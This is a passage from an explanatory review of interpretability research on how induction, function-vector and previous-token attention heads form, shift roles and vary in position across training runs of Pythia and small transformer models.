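In all seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens), long after the induction heads. Induction scores rose steeply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores kept rising slowly until the end of training.

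The later date may partly reflect what the models could do. A head can't get a high function-vector score on translation, for example, until the model knows enough vocabulary to translate. Some heads may have begun to summarise tasks before step 16,000 without much effect on the models' answers.

Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, some as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt highlight L8H17 in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia as an example.

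They don't report how many heads made this change, but the way they chose heads sets an upper limit. They took the top 2% of heads in each model by function-vector score:

| Pythia model | Heads in total | Top 2% (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 48 | 1 |
| 160M | 144 | 3 |
| 410M | 384 | 8 |
| 1B | 128 | 3 |
| 1.4B | 384 | 8 |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 20 |
| 6.9B | 1,024 | 20 |

The total is about 63 heads, nearly two thirds of them in the two largest models. In Pythia 1B, "many" means at most three heads. The one head from the smallest model hardly counts, because function-vector scores were very low throughout that model.

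Yin and Steinhardt worked backwards from the heads that scored highest at the end of training. They show that many function-vector heads used to be induction heads, but not what share of early induction heads became function-vector heads. An early induction head that ended as an attention sink would be in neither of their final groups. If a model had 20 early induction heads and five became function-vector heads, their finding wouldn't show what happened to the other 15.

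They found no head that changed in the opposite direction, from function-vector head to induction head. But function-vector heads appear much later, which left less time for such a change. The finding would be more informative if both kinds of head had formed at the same time.

Kapl and colleagues later tracked both scores in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. But they averaged the top 2% of heads separately at each checkpoint, so their curves can't show whether individual heads moved from one group to the other.

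#### Why would an induction head turn into one?

Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. One is that induction is an early, simpler version of the function-vector mechanism, and heads switch to the later mechanism because it is better at learning from examples. The other is that these heads do both induction and function-vector work, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided among more uses.

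The ablations mostly support the first explanation, according to Yin and Steinhardt. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads and tested each model on 19 tasks they hadn't used to find the function-vector heads. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed function-vector heads but kept the top induction heads. Removing induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads did little harm in the larger models. The smallest model relied on both kinds about equally.

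They argue that if function-vector heads worked by combining induction with something else, those that do no induction shouldn't matter so much. But when choosing which heads to remove, they excluded only the top 2% by induction score, and in most models the average function-vector head scores higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads. Many of the heads they removed could therefore still have been doing some induction, so the second explanation remains possible.

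The first explanation has its own difficulty, which the paper acknowledges. Some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so a head can become a function-vector head without first doing induction.

Yin and Steinhardt also cite the depth of the heads, since function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers, where more complex processing might happen. Their statistical tests give limited support for this difference in depth, which was significant in the 160-million-parameter Pythia (p = 0.02) but not in Pythia 1B (p = 0.44).

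Induction may be a convenient starting point for a head that later summarises the task. At the last colon in "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", an induction head attends to the words that follow the earlier colons, "cold" and "small". A head that summarises the task also needs information about these answers, so training would only have to change what the head copies from them, while leaving much of its attention pattern in place. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why the two scores tend to correlate.

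Function-vector heads haven't completely replaced induction heads, because the effect of removing either kind depends on the measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Induction heads still help predict ordinary text late in the context, even in models whose few-shot performance hardly depends on them.

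A large fall in accuracy after removing a head doesn't show what that head contributes to a task. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compares function-vector heads with concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word instead of the exact token. In Llama models, transferring the outputs of function-vector heads from one translation prompt to another changed the language of the answer, while transferring those of concept induction heads changed its meaning. Removing either kind hurt translation because the model needs both.

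Heads that stop copying random tokens could also have become concept induction heads, which work only on meaningful text. Neither Xu nor Yin and Steinhardt tested for this.

### Could a head have more than one of these fates?

A head could count as both an attention sink and a function-vector head, because the two tests use different text. Xu identifies sinks on sequences of random tokens, which contain no task to summarise. A function-vector head might well attend mostly to the first token there and become active only when a prompt contains examples. Xu's finding that Pythia's dropouts no longer mattered also applies only to induction on random tokens, so those heads could still have been important for something else.

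The published results can't settle this even for Pythia 1B, which both studies include. Yin and Steinhardt used the version trained on the Pile with near-duplicates removed, while Xu appears to have used the one trained on the full Pile. Because these are separate training runs, L5H7 may not do the same job in both. A simple test would be to measure the function-vector scores of Xu's three dropouts in the version Xu used.

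Some heads may stop doing induction much earlier and for other reasons. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) retrained small Pythia models while adding or removing the training samples that most affected a chosen induction head. In the 14-million-parameter model, no head's induction score changed by more than about 0.1, and the same heads remained induction heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head stopped doing induction after its score fell by 0.26, while other heads became stronger.

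The changes to the 160-million-parameter model's data began at step 600, when induction heads were still forming. Attention sinks and function-vector heads both seem to form later in Pythia, so neither is likely to explain such an early loss. Competition between heads learning the same thing seems more plausible. But the comparison may be between runs with and without the changed data, in which case the head may never have become an induction head in one of them. The researchers don't establish what the head did instead.

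## Does the behaviour last while the heads change?

Models trained on ordinary text seem to keep the ability to continue repeated passages until the end of training, even when some of the heads responsible change. Most of the evidence is indirect because the measures also reflect other abilities. On one direct test, however, Pythia 1B and OLMoE did markedly worse at the end of training than when their induction heads formed. Small models trained on artificial data can lose in-context learning altogether, but the reasons for this loss apply only partly to ordinary text.

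### What stays level after the phase change?

After its early jump, the in-context learning score stays at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues found this in models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters. The score is the difference between two losses, so both losses can keep falling while the score stays constant.

The score would also stay level if induction weakened while other uses of the context improved enough to offset it. This could happen, since function-vector heads develop after the phase change. But Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from finished models still lowers the score, so induction still contributes to it.

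Performance on specific tasks rarely falls either. Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on four tasks and found only two notable declines. The 2.8-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at choosing pronouns, and the 70-million-parameter model got clearly worse at verb agreement late in training. Both tasks depend mostly on MLPs, so neither decline is much evidence about induction. The two tasks that use induction heads, completing a name and completing a year, showed no marked decline.

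### How steady is the method for completing a name?

The best evidence that a model can keep its method while changing its heads comes from indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to name Mary as the person John gave a drink to. Researchers measure success by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary".

Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished Pythia models do this:

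1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

They then used path patching to measure how much each kind of head contributes. They ran the model on the normal prompt and on a corrupted one, in which Mary gives the drink. Next, they replaced one head's output with its output from the corrupted run, held all the other heads at their normal values, and recorded what changed in the heads that receive the output. They put only that change into a final run and took the resulting change in the logit difference as the effect of that path.

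For each step, they calculated:

ratio = total effect of the expected kinds of head ÷ total effect of all heads that act at that step

| Expected heads | What they act on | Ratio after the circuit forms |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover and copy-suppression heads | The logits | Above 70% |
| S-inhibition heads | Name-mover heads | Generally above 50% |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

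Tigges and colleagues tracked these ratios in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used every checkpoint after the circuit had formed for the smallest model, and about a third of the checkpoints for the others. The ratios stayed level, with no sudden shift when individual heads changed function.

The researchers reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so a ratio could stay at 60% even if every head contributing to it had changed. The ratios are therefore a good test of whether the method lasts, and they show that the same kinds of head keep producing most of the effect at each step.

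These results are weaker evidence about induction, because the ratio for the first step combines induction heads with duplicate-token heads. If induction heads supplied 45% of the effect early on and duplicate-token heads supplied 15%, the two could later swap shares without changing the 60% total. This is less of a worry in the 160-million-parameter model, whose finished circuit has no duplicate-token heads.

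A ratio also measures a share of the effect, so it would stay the same if every head's effect halved. A head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to count. That test is easy to pass because most heads do very little induction, although the researchers also inspected the heads' attention patterns.

The task also uses only part of induction. At the second "John", an induction head attends to "and", the word after the first "John". The model doesn't have to predict "and" there, only detect that "John" is a repeat, so a steady ratio doesn't show that these heads can still raise the score of the token they attend to.

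### Does induction itself get weaker?

Attention to the induction target changes little in the heads that keep doing induction. In Pythia 1B, L4H4's share dips slightly midway through training and then recovers. Xu also found that the number of strong induction heads stays flat or falls slightly after they form, much like the induction scores Yin and Steinhardt tracked. These changes are too small to suggest that the behaviour is disappearing.

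Xu's accuracy figures are harder to dismiss. Pythia 1B and OLMoE must both have got more than 10% of the synthetic sequences right when their induction heads formed, but they ended at 4.1% and 4.8% respectively, a fall of more than half in each model.

In Pythia, the change of heads could explain this fall in accuracy. The three heads that later dropped out contributed 10.2 points of accuracy at formation but nothing measurable by the end, when accuracy was at least six points lower. If losing them caused the fall, the other heads did not fully make up for the loss on this test.

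The other possibility is that the finished model gives less weight to a single repeat. Each test sequence contains one repeated pair among 256 mostly random tokens, which is weak evidence that the pair will be completed again. Li tested longer repeats and found that the finished 410-million-parameter Pythia had a loss of 0.52 nats on repeated random sequences, which corresponds to a typical probability of 59% for the right token. That was a different model and an easier test, but the result makes it unlikely that finished Pythia models have lost the ability to do induction.

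Running both tests on the same checkpoints would help separate these explanations. If accuracy falls only for single repeats, the model probably now needs more evidence before it copies. If predictions also get worse on long repeats, induction has weakened.

### Why does in-context learning fade in some small models?

The clearest cases of fading come from models that can solve their training task either from the context or from memory. Singh, Chan and colleagues (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023) trained 12-layer models on handwritten characters. Each sequence has eight labelled characters, then a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight belong to the same class as the ninth, so the model can copy their label. The model can also memorise the label, because each class keeps the same one throughout training.

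To test for in-context learning, the researchers changed the labels to 0 and 1 and reassigned them in each sequence, so labels memorised during training were no help. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

The speed of the decline depended on the data. With 12,800 classes of 20 characters, in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly than with 1,600 classes of 160, although the total number of characters was the same. Making some classes moderately more common than others delayed the peak and slowed the decline, but an extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning from appearing. Deeper models didn't keep in-context learning for longer, but L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights,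 seemed to stop the decline for as long as the runs lasted.

Singh and colleagues point out that language has many different words and skewed word frequencies, which might explain why nobody had documented such fading in large language models. They didn't test any large language models, but they replaced the characters in their experiment with token embeddings from a language model. In-context learning still faded whenever it had appeared, though the task was the same labelling exercise.

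#### The same heads, used for something else

A follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that the heads can stay while the behaviour changes, the reverse of what happens in Pythia. The study used a two-layer model and sequences with only two labelled characters before the query. The model eventually settled on a mixture of memorisation and context use, giving the label it had memorised for the query's class only if that label appeared somewhere in the context.

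The researchers swapped labels to tell which strategy a model was using. Suppose class X always has label 24 in training and class Y always has label 25. The test sequence shows X with 25 and Y with 24, and the model must then label another X. It answers 25 if it relies on the context and 24 if it relies on memory. The models shifted from relying on context to relying on memory.

The second-layer heads, which had formed as induction heads, hardly changed during this switch. When the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the models behaved almost as before at every point after the initial learning. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the behaviour stopped changing. The first-layer heads had shifted from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, so the second layer no longer received the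 previous-token information that induction requires.

In the Pythia models that Li examined, there is no sign that different heads take over the behaviour. Their main previous-token heads were strong by step 1,000, and the finished models still depend on them for repeated sequences.

#### Why memory wins in the small model

Singh and colleagues summarise the competition in a simplified loss:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × (the squared size of a ⊗ d)

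E₁ is the error of the in-context strategy and E₂ is the error of the memory strategy. Each strategy has one part of its own, a or d, and they share two other parts, which represent the second layer. The last term penalises having a and d at once, because the first-layer heads can't fully support both strategies.

If μ is greater than zero, only the memory strategy can bring the loss to zero. In the simulation, a has 20 numbers to learn and d has 160, so the in-context strategy forms first. Then d slowly catches up, and the penalty pushes a back to zero. If μ is zero, the in-context strategy is as good as the memory strategy, so the model keeps it.

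In the original data, the query and its match in the context are usually different drawings of the same character, which makes them harder to match. In an experiment relevant to induction heads, the researchers made the two images identical, and in-context learning lasted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model, although the decline there is slow even with the original data.

Literal induction always matches identical tokens, so it resembles the case in which in-context learning lasts. Memory is also much less useful in ordinary text than in these experiments. In the two-layer model, memory had taken over after about 20 million sequences, when each of the 12,800 classes had been the query about 1,600 times. In ordinary text, a new document will often pair names that the language model has never seen together, so the model can predict that one follows the other only from the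 context. These experiments show that in-context learning can fade, but they are weak evidence that induction fades in ordinary pretraining.

### Do public checkpoints show any fading?

One kind of in-context learning does fade in models trained on ordinary text. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced a word's embedding (its starting vector) with random numbers, so that only the context provided information about the word. They then tested whether models could handle the word.

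In one study, researchers used public checkpoints of BERT, which fills in missing words, and trained a simple classifier to read parts of speech from its internal states. In a sentence like "the gluck is wug", word position shows that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" is an adjective. The classifier's accuracy on words with random embeddings rose early in BERT's training and then fell to chance. Context also made less difference for ordinary words as training went on, because their embeddings increasingly encoded their part of speech.

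The researchers found a similar pattern in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and this result bears more directly on induction heads. They gave the model syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are" and compared the probabilities it assigned to Z and Y. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, but when X had a random embedding, it peaked early and then fell below chance.

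This is weak evidence that induction fades. The prompt ends with "X are", which appeared once before, followed by Y, so a head that matches both words would promote Y, the wrong answer. Accuracy below chance could even mean that induction is still working and the model has failed to override it.

A random embedding is also different from a random token. The usual induction tests draw random tokens from the vocabulary, and the model has learned embeddings for those. In an artificial task, Anand and colleagues found that learned embeddings ended up far from random ones, so a head could keep working on all the familiar tokens and still fail on a new vector. The rule "after A B ... A, predict B" may apply to any token early in training, and later only to tokens that have appeared often enough in the training data.

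That ability may be fairly easy to restore. The researchers trained GPT-2 large for another 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random embeddings. Its accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 93%, while its accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed. After the same extra training without random embeddings, its accuracy with an unseen token was still well below chance. So the model could quickly learn to do with unfamiliar vectors what it already did with letters.

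### How could heads change places without a visible loss?

Several heads may do induction at once, so the model can lose one without failing. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this most clearly in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained another two-layer model on labels that changed with every sequence, so it had to use the context. All eight heads in its second layer learned to do induction to some degree. The strongest got about 98% of the answers right by itself, and the other seven together did about as well without it. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference.

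This works because the heads' contributions add up. Suppose that only two answers are plausible and that each of three heads adds 3 to the right answer's lead in logits:

probability of the right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

Losing one of the three heads cuts the lead from 9 to 6, but the probability falls only from 99.99% to 99.8%. Predictions on ordinary text are less certain, so losing a head should matter more there. If the lead falls from 1 to 0, the probability falls from 73% to 50%.

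Singh and colleagues ran these removals only at the end of training. Xu's removals at two checkpoints come closest to testing redundancy over time. They suggest that early redundancy in Pythia 1B was incomplete. When induction heads first appeared, the model had at least two strong ones besides the three that later dropped out, but removing those three still caused a 10.2-point drop.

#### Compensation by other heads

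Other heads could also make up for a loss, either immediately or through further training. In the immediate kind, called self-repair, later components sometimes change their output when researchers remove a component, and partly restore the answer. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair could help keep performance stable while heads change, but they leave this to future work. Their ratios can't reveal self-repair because path patching holds the other heads fixed. Xu's method lets later heads respond, so the 10.2-point loss is what remained after any self-repair.

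Compensation through training would take longer, but the formula above shows why it might happen. The slope of the loss with respect to any one head's contribution is:

slope = −(1 − probability of the right answer)

If one head weakens and the probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 80%, the slope of the loss with respect to that answer's logit doubles from −0.1 to −0.2. Training then pushes harder on every head that can help raise the probability. This calculation is simplified, and no one has measured the effect in Pythia's checkpoints.

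#### Little pressure on which head does it

The slope of the loss is the same whichever head makes the contribution, so training does little to favour one head over another. Singh and colleagues found support for this when they retrained their small model with only one second-layer head active at a time. Each of the eight heads learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full set. The head that learned fastest by itself was also the strongest in the full model, but the second strongest was one of the slower ones, so how fast a head learns by itself doesn't determine its eventual role.

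A new induction head may not need a whole new circuit either, because it could learn to read information that is already available. In the same model, several induction heads used the output of several previous-token heads, with no fixed pairs. Similarly, Li found that in Pythia, L5H2 was the earlier head most strongly connected to each of three induction heads.

If it doesn't matter which heads perform induction, heads could change places, but that doesn't explain why a strong head would lose nearly all its attention to the target. The head probably weakens because it takes on another function, such as summarising a task. Researchers have seen individual heads take on new functions across checkpoints, but they haven't shown that the new function causes the old one to weaken.

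The order of events would help decide between these explanations. Pythia 1B has 141 public checkpoints from step 3,000 onwards, and Xu's main comparison uses four of them. Researchers could use the rest to track the contributions of L5H7, which weakened, and L7H0, which joined late, along with the model's loss on repeated sequences. If L7H0 became strong first, L5H7 may have been free to change. If L5H7 weakened first and the loss briefly rose, L7H0 more likely grew to compensate. Xu's main comparison could easily have missed such a brief rise, because one of the gaps between its checkpoints covers 220 billion tokens.

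## Would a second training run put the heads in the same places?

In a second run, different heads would most likely become the previous-token and induction heads, though at about the same point in training and at roughly the same depth. In the most direct test so far, three runs started with the same random weights in every layer and ended with no induction head in common.

This is a separate question from whether the same heads keep doing induction during a run. L4H4 in Pythia 1B kept doing induction until the end of training, but that doesn't mean L4H4 would probably do induction in a rerun. Induction could also move between heads during every run and still always end up in the same ones.

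### Why a head's number means little in another run

Swapping all the weights of head 3 with those of head 7 in the same layer would not change the model's predictions, because the layer adds up its heads' outputs. The head numbers are only labels that identify a head throughout a run. Head 3's weights at step 2,000 developed from its weights at step 1,000, but head 3 in one run does not correspond to head 3 in another.

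An induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head it depends on, so we should expect its layer to be more consistent between training runs than its number within that layer.

If two heads in a layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical updates and never become different. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows, in a simplified model, that heads can specialise only because of differences in their initial weights or randomness in the training updates. A new seed normally changes both, so it could change which head gets which function.

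### Do previous-token heads form at the same time and depth?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models read ten English stories at 16 checkpoints, most of them at or before step 1,000. Trott scored each head by its average attention to the preceding token:

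1-back score = (1/(n − 1)) × the sum, for i from 2 to n, of the attention from token i to token i − 1

In every seed, the strongest head's score rose steeply at around step 1,000. The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes, attention to the preceding token was generally highest in the middle layers and lower in the late ones, but the exact depth varied.

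Larger models had slightly earlier, steeper and higher curves. The earlier start may be partly an effect of the measure, which dates the start by when the curve's slope passes fixed thresholds. A steeper curve passes them sooner even if both curves begin to rise together. A model with 384 heads also has more chances of containing a high-scoring head than a model with 24. The result is therefore compatible with Li's finding that the main previous-token heads of two Pythia models had the same scores at steps 512 and 1,000.

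Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found much the same for heads that help interpret ambiguous words, for example by attending from "lamb" to "marinated". They tested nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia at all 154 checkpoints. The largest changes in attention always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Some of these may be the heads that Trott found, since the helpful word usually comes just before the ambiguous one.

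The heads' influence also changed within a single run of the same model. At step 2,000, removing both L3H1 and L3H2 did much more damage than removing either alone. By the end of training, removing L3H2 alone did nearly as much damage as removing both, so L3H1 had lost most of its influence. Comparing final checkpoints from different seeds would not have shown this change.

Neither study measured induction heads. An older paper, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), did, but only in two-layer models trained from three seeds. All three runs had previous-token and induction heads, but the induction heads were L1H6 and L1H7 in the original run, L1H0 in the second and L1H6 in the third. The repeat of L1H6 is little evidence of a stable location, because a randomly chosen head in that eight-head layer would match one of the original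 two a quarter of the time.

### Can researchers match heads without using their numbers?

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by what they attend to. They trained 50 copies of each of their models with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each 12-layer model. For each head in one copy, they looked for the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern:

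stability of a head = the average, over the other copies, of its similarity to its best match

The first layer of an eight-layer model had an average stability of about 1.0, but the fifth had about 0.70. Middle layers were generally the least stable. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most of the best matches came from the same layer, though in the middle of the model they more often came from a neighbouring one. This is good evidence that a head's function is tied to its approximate depth.

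It is weaker evidence about induction heads, because they could look like attention sinks on short prompts where nothing repeats. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so scores from short prompts probably overstate how similar heads are.

Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that handles weight decay separately, made heads match better across copies of the deeper models, although the models predicted about equally well with or without it. In all the models, the residual stream was more similar between copies than the heads were, so different sets of heads can evidently produce similar overall results.

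### Same starting weights, different heads

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) directly compared induction heads across runs. They were studying pre-pretraining, a short stage of training on one set of text before the main training on another. They call a model that has been through the first stage a donor.

Their models had 127 million parameters and 144 heads across 12 layers. Before the second stage, the researchers discarded the donor's token embeddings, output matrix and tokenizer. They kept only the body (the weights of all the layers), so anything carried over from the donor had to be in it.

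For the comparison, they took one body and trained it three times on English text. The three runs had different embeddings, tokenizers and data orders, but exactly the same starting weights in every layer. They did this with a random body and with three donor bodies, each of which had trained on 100 million words of one of the following:

- English text
- English text with every word replaced by its part of speech, such as noun or verb
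- Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets in which every opening bracket must close but different types may cross

A head counted as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was above 0.3, and as a previous-token head if it put more than half its attention on the preceding token.

| Starting body | Kind of head | Heads found in all three runs | Heads found in at least one run | Average Jaccard overlap between two runs |
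|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Induction | 0 | 12 | 0.00 |
| Random | Previous-token | 0 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Shuffle-Dyck | Induction | 0 | 19 | 0.03 |
| Shuffle-Dyck | Previous-token | 1 | 8 | 0.34 |
| Parts of speech | Induction | 4 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Parts of speech | Previous-token | 3 | 6 | 0.63 |
| English | Induction | 3 | 4 | 0.83 |
| English | Previous-token | 2 | 6 | 0.44 |

With the random body, the three runs produced 12 induction heads in total, about four per run, and no head was an induction head in more than one run. If four of the 144 heads were picked at random for each run, there would be no overlap about 71% of the time, so the shared starting weights produced no more overlap than chance would. The induction scores of all 144 heads were also nearly uncorrelated between runs, with an average correlation of 0.01. The previous-token heads were slightly more consistent, with a correlation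 of 0.21.

With the English donor, three induction heads appeared in every run and a fourth in only one or two, which is why the overlap is 0.83 rather than 1. The three shared heads were also induction heads in the donor. Because all three runs started from that donor, the high overlap shows that induction heads carry over from a trained body, but not that two models trained separately on English would have them in the same places.

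The Shuffle-Dyck donor helps explain why. It had trained on just as many words but had formed no induction heads, and the runs that started from it developed induction heads in positions as scattered as those in runs from the random body. All three runs inherited one previous-token head, L1H11, from the donor, but different later heads learned induction in each run. A previous-token head in a fixed position is therefore not enough to determine where the induction heads form.

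### Would changing only the data order move the heads?

Fittschen and colleagues conclude that neither the architecture nor the initialisation determines where the heads form. Their experiment supports this for the layers' initial weights, but a new tokenizer and embeddings change every head's input from the first step. An ordinary rerun would keep the tokenizer and could keep the initial embeddings too. With both fixed, a different data order might move the heads less.

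*PolyPythias* has models that could test this. Its standard seeds change both the initial weights and the data order. It shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so the contents of the sequences also differ between seeds. The seeds Rivière and Trott used were therefore trained on different batches, although they describe them as having seen the same sequence of batches, so their results can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data.

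For the 160-million-parameter model, *PolyPythias* also lists three runs that change only the data order and three that change only the initial weights. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the released models in the second group have the same initial weights and data order as the original Pythia. Anyone who took them for new initialisations would wrongly conclude that the initial weights don't affect head positions.

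The three runs that changed only the data order share the original's initial weights, so they are the right ones to use. Researchers could run the prefix-matching test on all four models and compare the lists of heads. *PolyPythias* leaves the study of how induction heads form in each seed to future work.

Results from Tang and colleagues give some reason to expect more overlap than Fittschen and colleagues found. Tang and colleagues gave one model a preference for an animal, then trained a second model on number sequences the first had generated. In 47% of runs where the two models shared initial weights but not data order, the second model ended with a stronger preference for that animal than any control model had. With the same data order but different initial weights, this happened in 16% of runs. So shared initial weights seem to leave a lasting similarity between models, although this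 needn't mean that the same heads do the same things.

### What happens when researchers transplant the circuit?

Fittschen and colleagues also copied parts of the English donor into an otherwise random model. They trained the result on 30 million words and measured its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The random baseline reached a perplexity of 88.4 and the full donor 70.9. They reported each partial copy as a share of that difference:

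share of the gain = (baseline perplexity − the model's perplexity) ÷ (baseline perplexity − donor perplexity)

They also did the reverse, replacing the same parts of the full donor with random weights:

| Parts | Share of the gain when copied into a random model | Share left when randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
| Layer 0 and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| Layer 0 and four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
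| Layer 0, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads from the same layers | 37% | 28% |
| The same two previous-token and four induction heads, without layer 0 | 15% | 59% |

The transplanted circuit provided about four fifths of the donor's benefit with 7.7% of the model's weights. Most of those weights were in layer 0, which provided little of the benefit by itself. Adding the circuit's six heads to layer 0 raised the share of the benefit by 65 percentage points, compared with 23 points for six random heads.

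The heads need layer 0 because the donor's previous-token heads rely on its MLP to find the preceding token. The MLP adds nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use this vector to attend based on distance rather than on which tokens are present. When the researchers removed the MLP's output, L1H8's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, L1H8 worked as well as before.

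With a constant input, the rotary position encoding makes the head's attention score at distance d a sum of waves:

score at distance d = the sum, over rotation speeds θ, of A × cos(d × θ − φ)

A is the strength at each speed and φ is an offset. If φ equals θ, every wave peaks at d = 1, the preceding token. In the donor's L1H8, the fast rotations produce this peak and the slow ones lower the scores of more distant tokens.

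#### Building the circuit by hand

The donor's weights might also have contained some knowledge of English, so Fittschen and colleagues built a circuit by hand in a random model. They used statistics measured on the donor but copied none of its weights. They set up the waves described above for the previous-token heads and gave the induction heads the usual matching rule.

The four hand-built induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81 before any training. After 30 million words, the model's perplexity was 70.5, slightly better than the full donor's. The benefit therefore came from having a working induction circuit. The induction heads also stayed where the researchers had put them.

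The experiments used the donor's own head positions. Since heads in a layer are interchangeable, other positions in the same layers should work as well. Moving the circuit to different layers might not work, because other layers receive different information.

### Why the head start disappeared

During a 100-million-word run, the model with the English donor's body had a perplexity up to 30% lower than the baseline's. Most of that advantage disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words, as the baseline formed its own induction heads. By the end, the difference was about 4%. The part-of-speech donor's advantage peaked at 17% and fell to zero.

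In separate runs of 300 million words, the English donor was only 1% better than the baseline, which is within the variation between seeds. The Shuffle-Dyck donor, which had no induction circuit, was 3% better. Donors whose first stage was just 1 million words of English, German or Turkish were still 6% to 13% worse than the baseline after 100 million words.

The baseline also provides a new test of the equation from Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts when induction heads start to form. Fittschen and colleagues used batches of eight 2,048-token sequences, for which the equation predicts a start at about 39 million tokens. The baseline formed the heads between about 21 and 42 million tokens, close to the prediction even though the architecture, data and tokenizer were different. Aoyama and colleagues had also found that repeating a run with a new seed hardly changed when the heads formed.

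### What fixes a head's position?

The best explanation is that induction heads end up wherever a working circuit forms first. In a randomly initialized model, many heads could learn induction, and small differences in the weights or data determine which ones do. Once a circuit works, further training can improve it instead of building another. This would explain why the English donor's heads stayed in place even though the model had to learn a completely new vocabulary.

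It would also explain why Li couldn't identify the future previous-token head from its early weights. A head's initial advantage may be too small to detect, or may depend on text the model hasn't been trained on yet.

Which heads do induction can change after the circuit starts working, as happened in Pythia 1B and OLMoE. The runs by Fittschen and colleagues were too short to test for such changes. Their 100-million-word runs lasted about three to seven times as long as the baseline took to form induction heads, whereas Pythia trains for about 140 times as long as it takes to reach its first public checkpoint with strong induction heads. Nobody has checked whether different seeds lose and gain induction heads at similar points late in training.

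### What could we predict about a new run?

In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the main previous-token head is L5H2, which feeds induction heads in layers 8, 10 and 11. If someone retrained the model with a new seed, we could expect a strong previous-token head by about step 1,000 or 2,000, probably in the early or middle layers, and induction heads in later layers soon afterwards.

We couldn't expect the previous-token head to be L5H2 again. Even if it formed in layer 5, it would have only a 1 in 16 chance of being head 2, unless the shared architecture or data favoured that head. Another run of Pythia 1B might also have a strong early induction head that weakens, but there is no reason to expect it to be L5H7. To study the same function in a new run, researchers should test all the heads again instead of reusing the old list.
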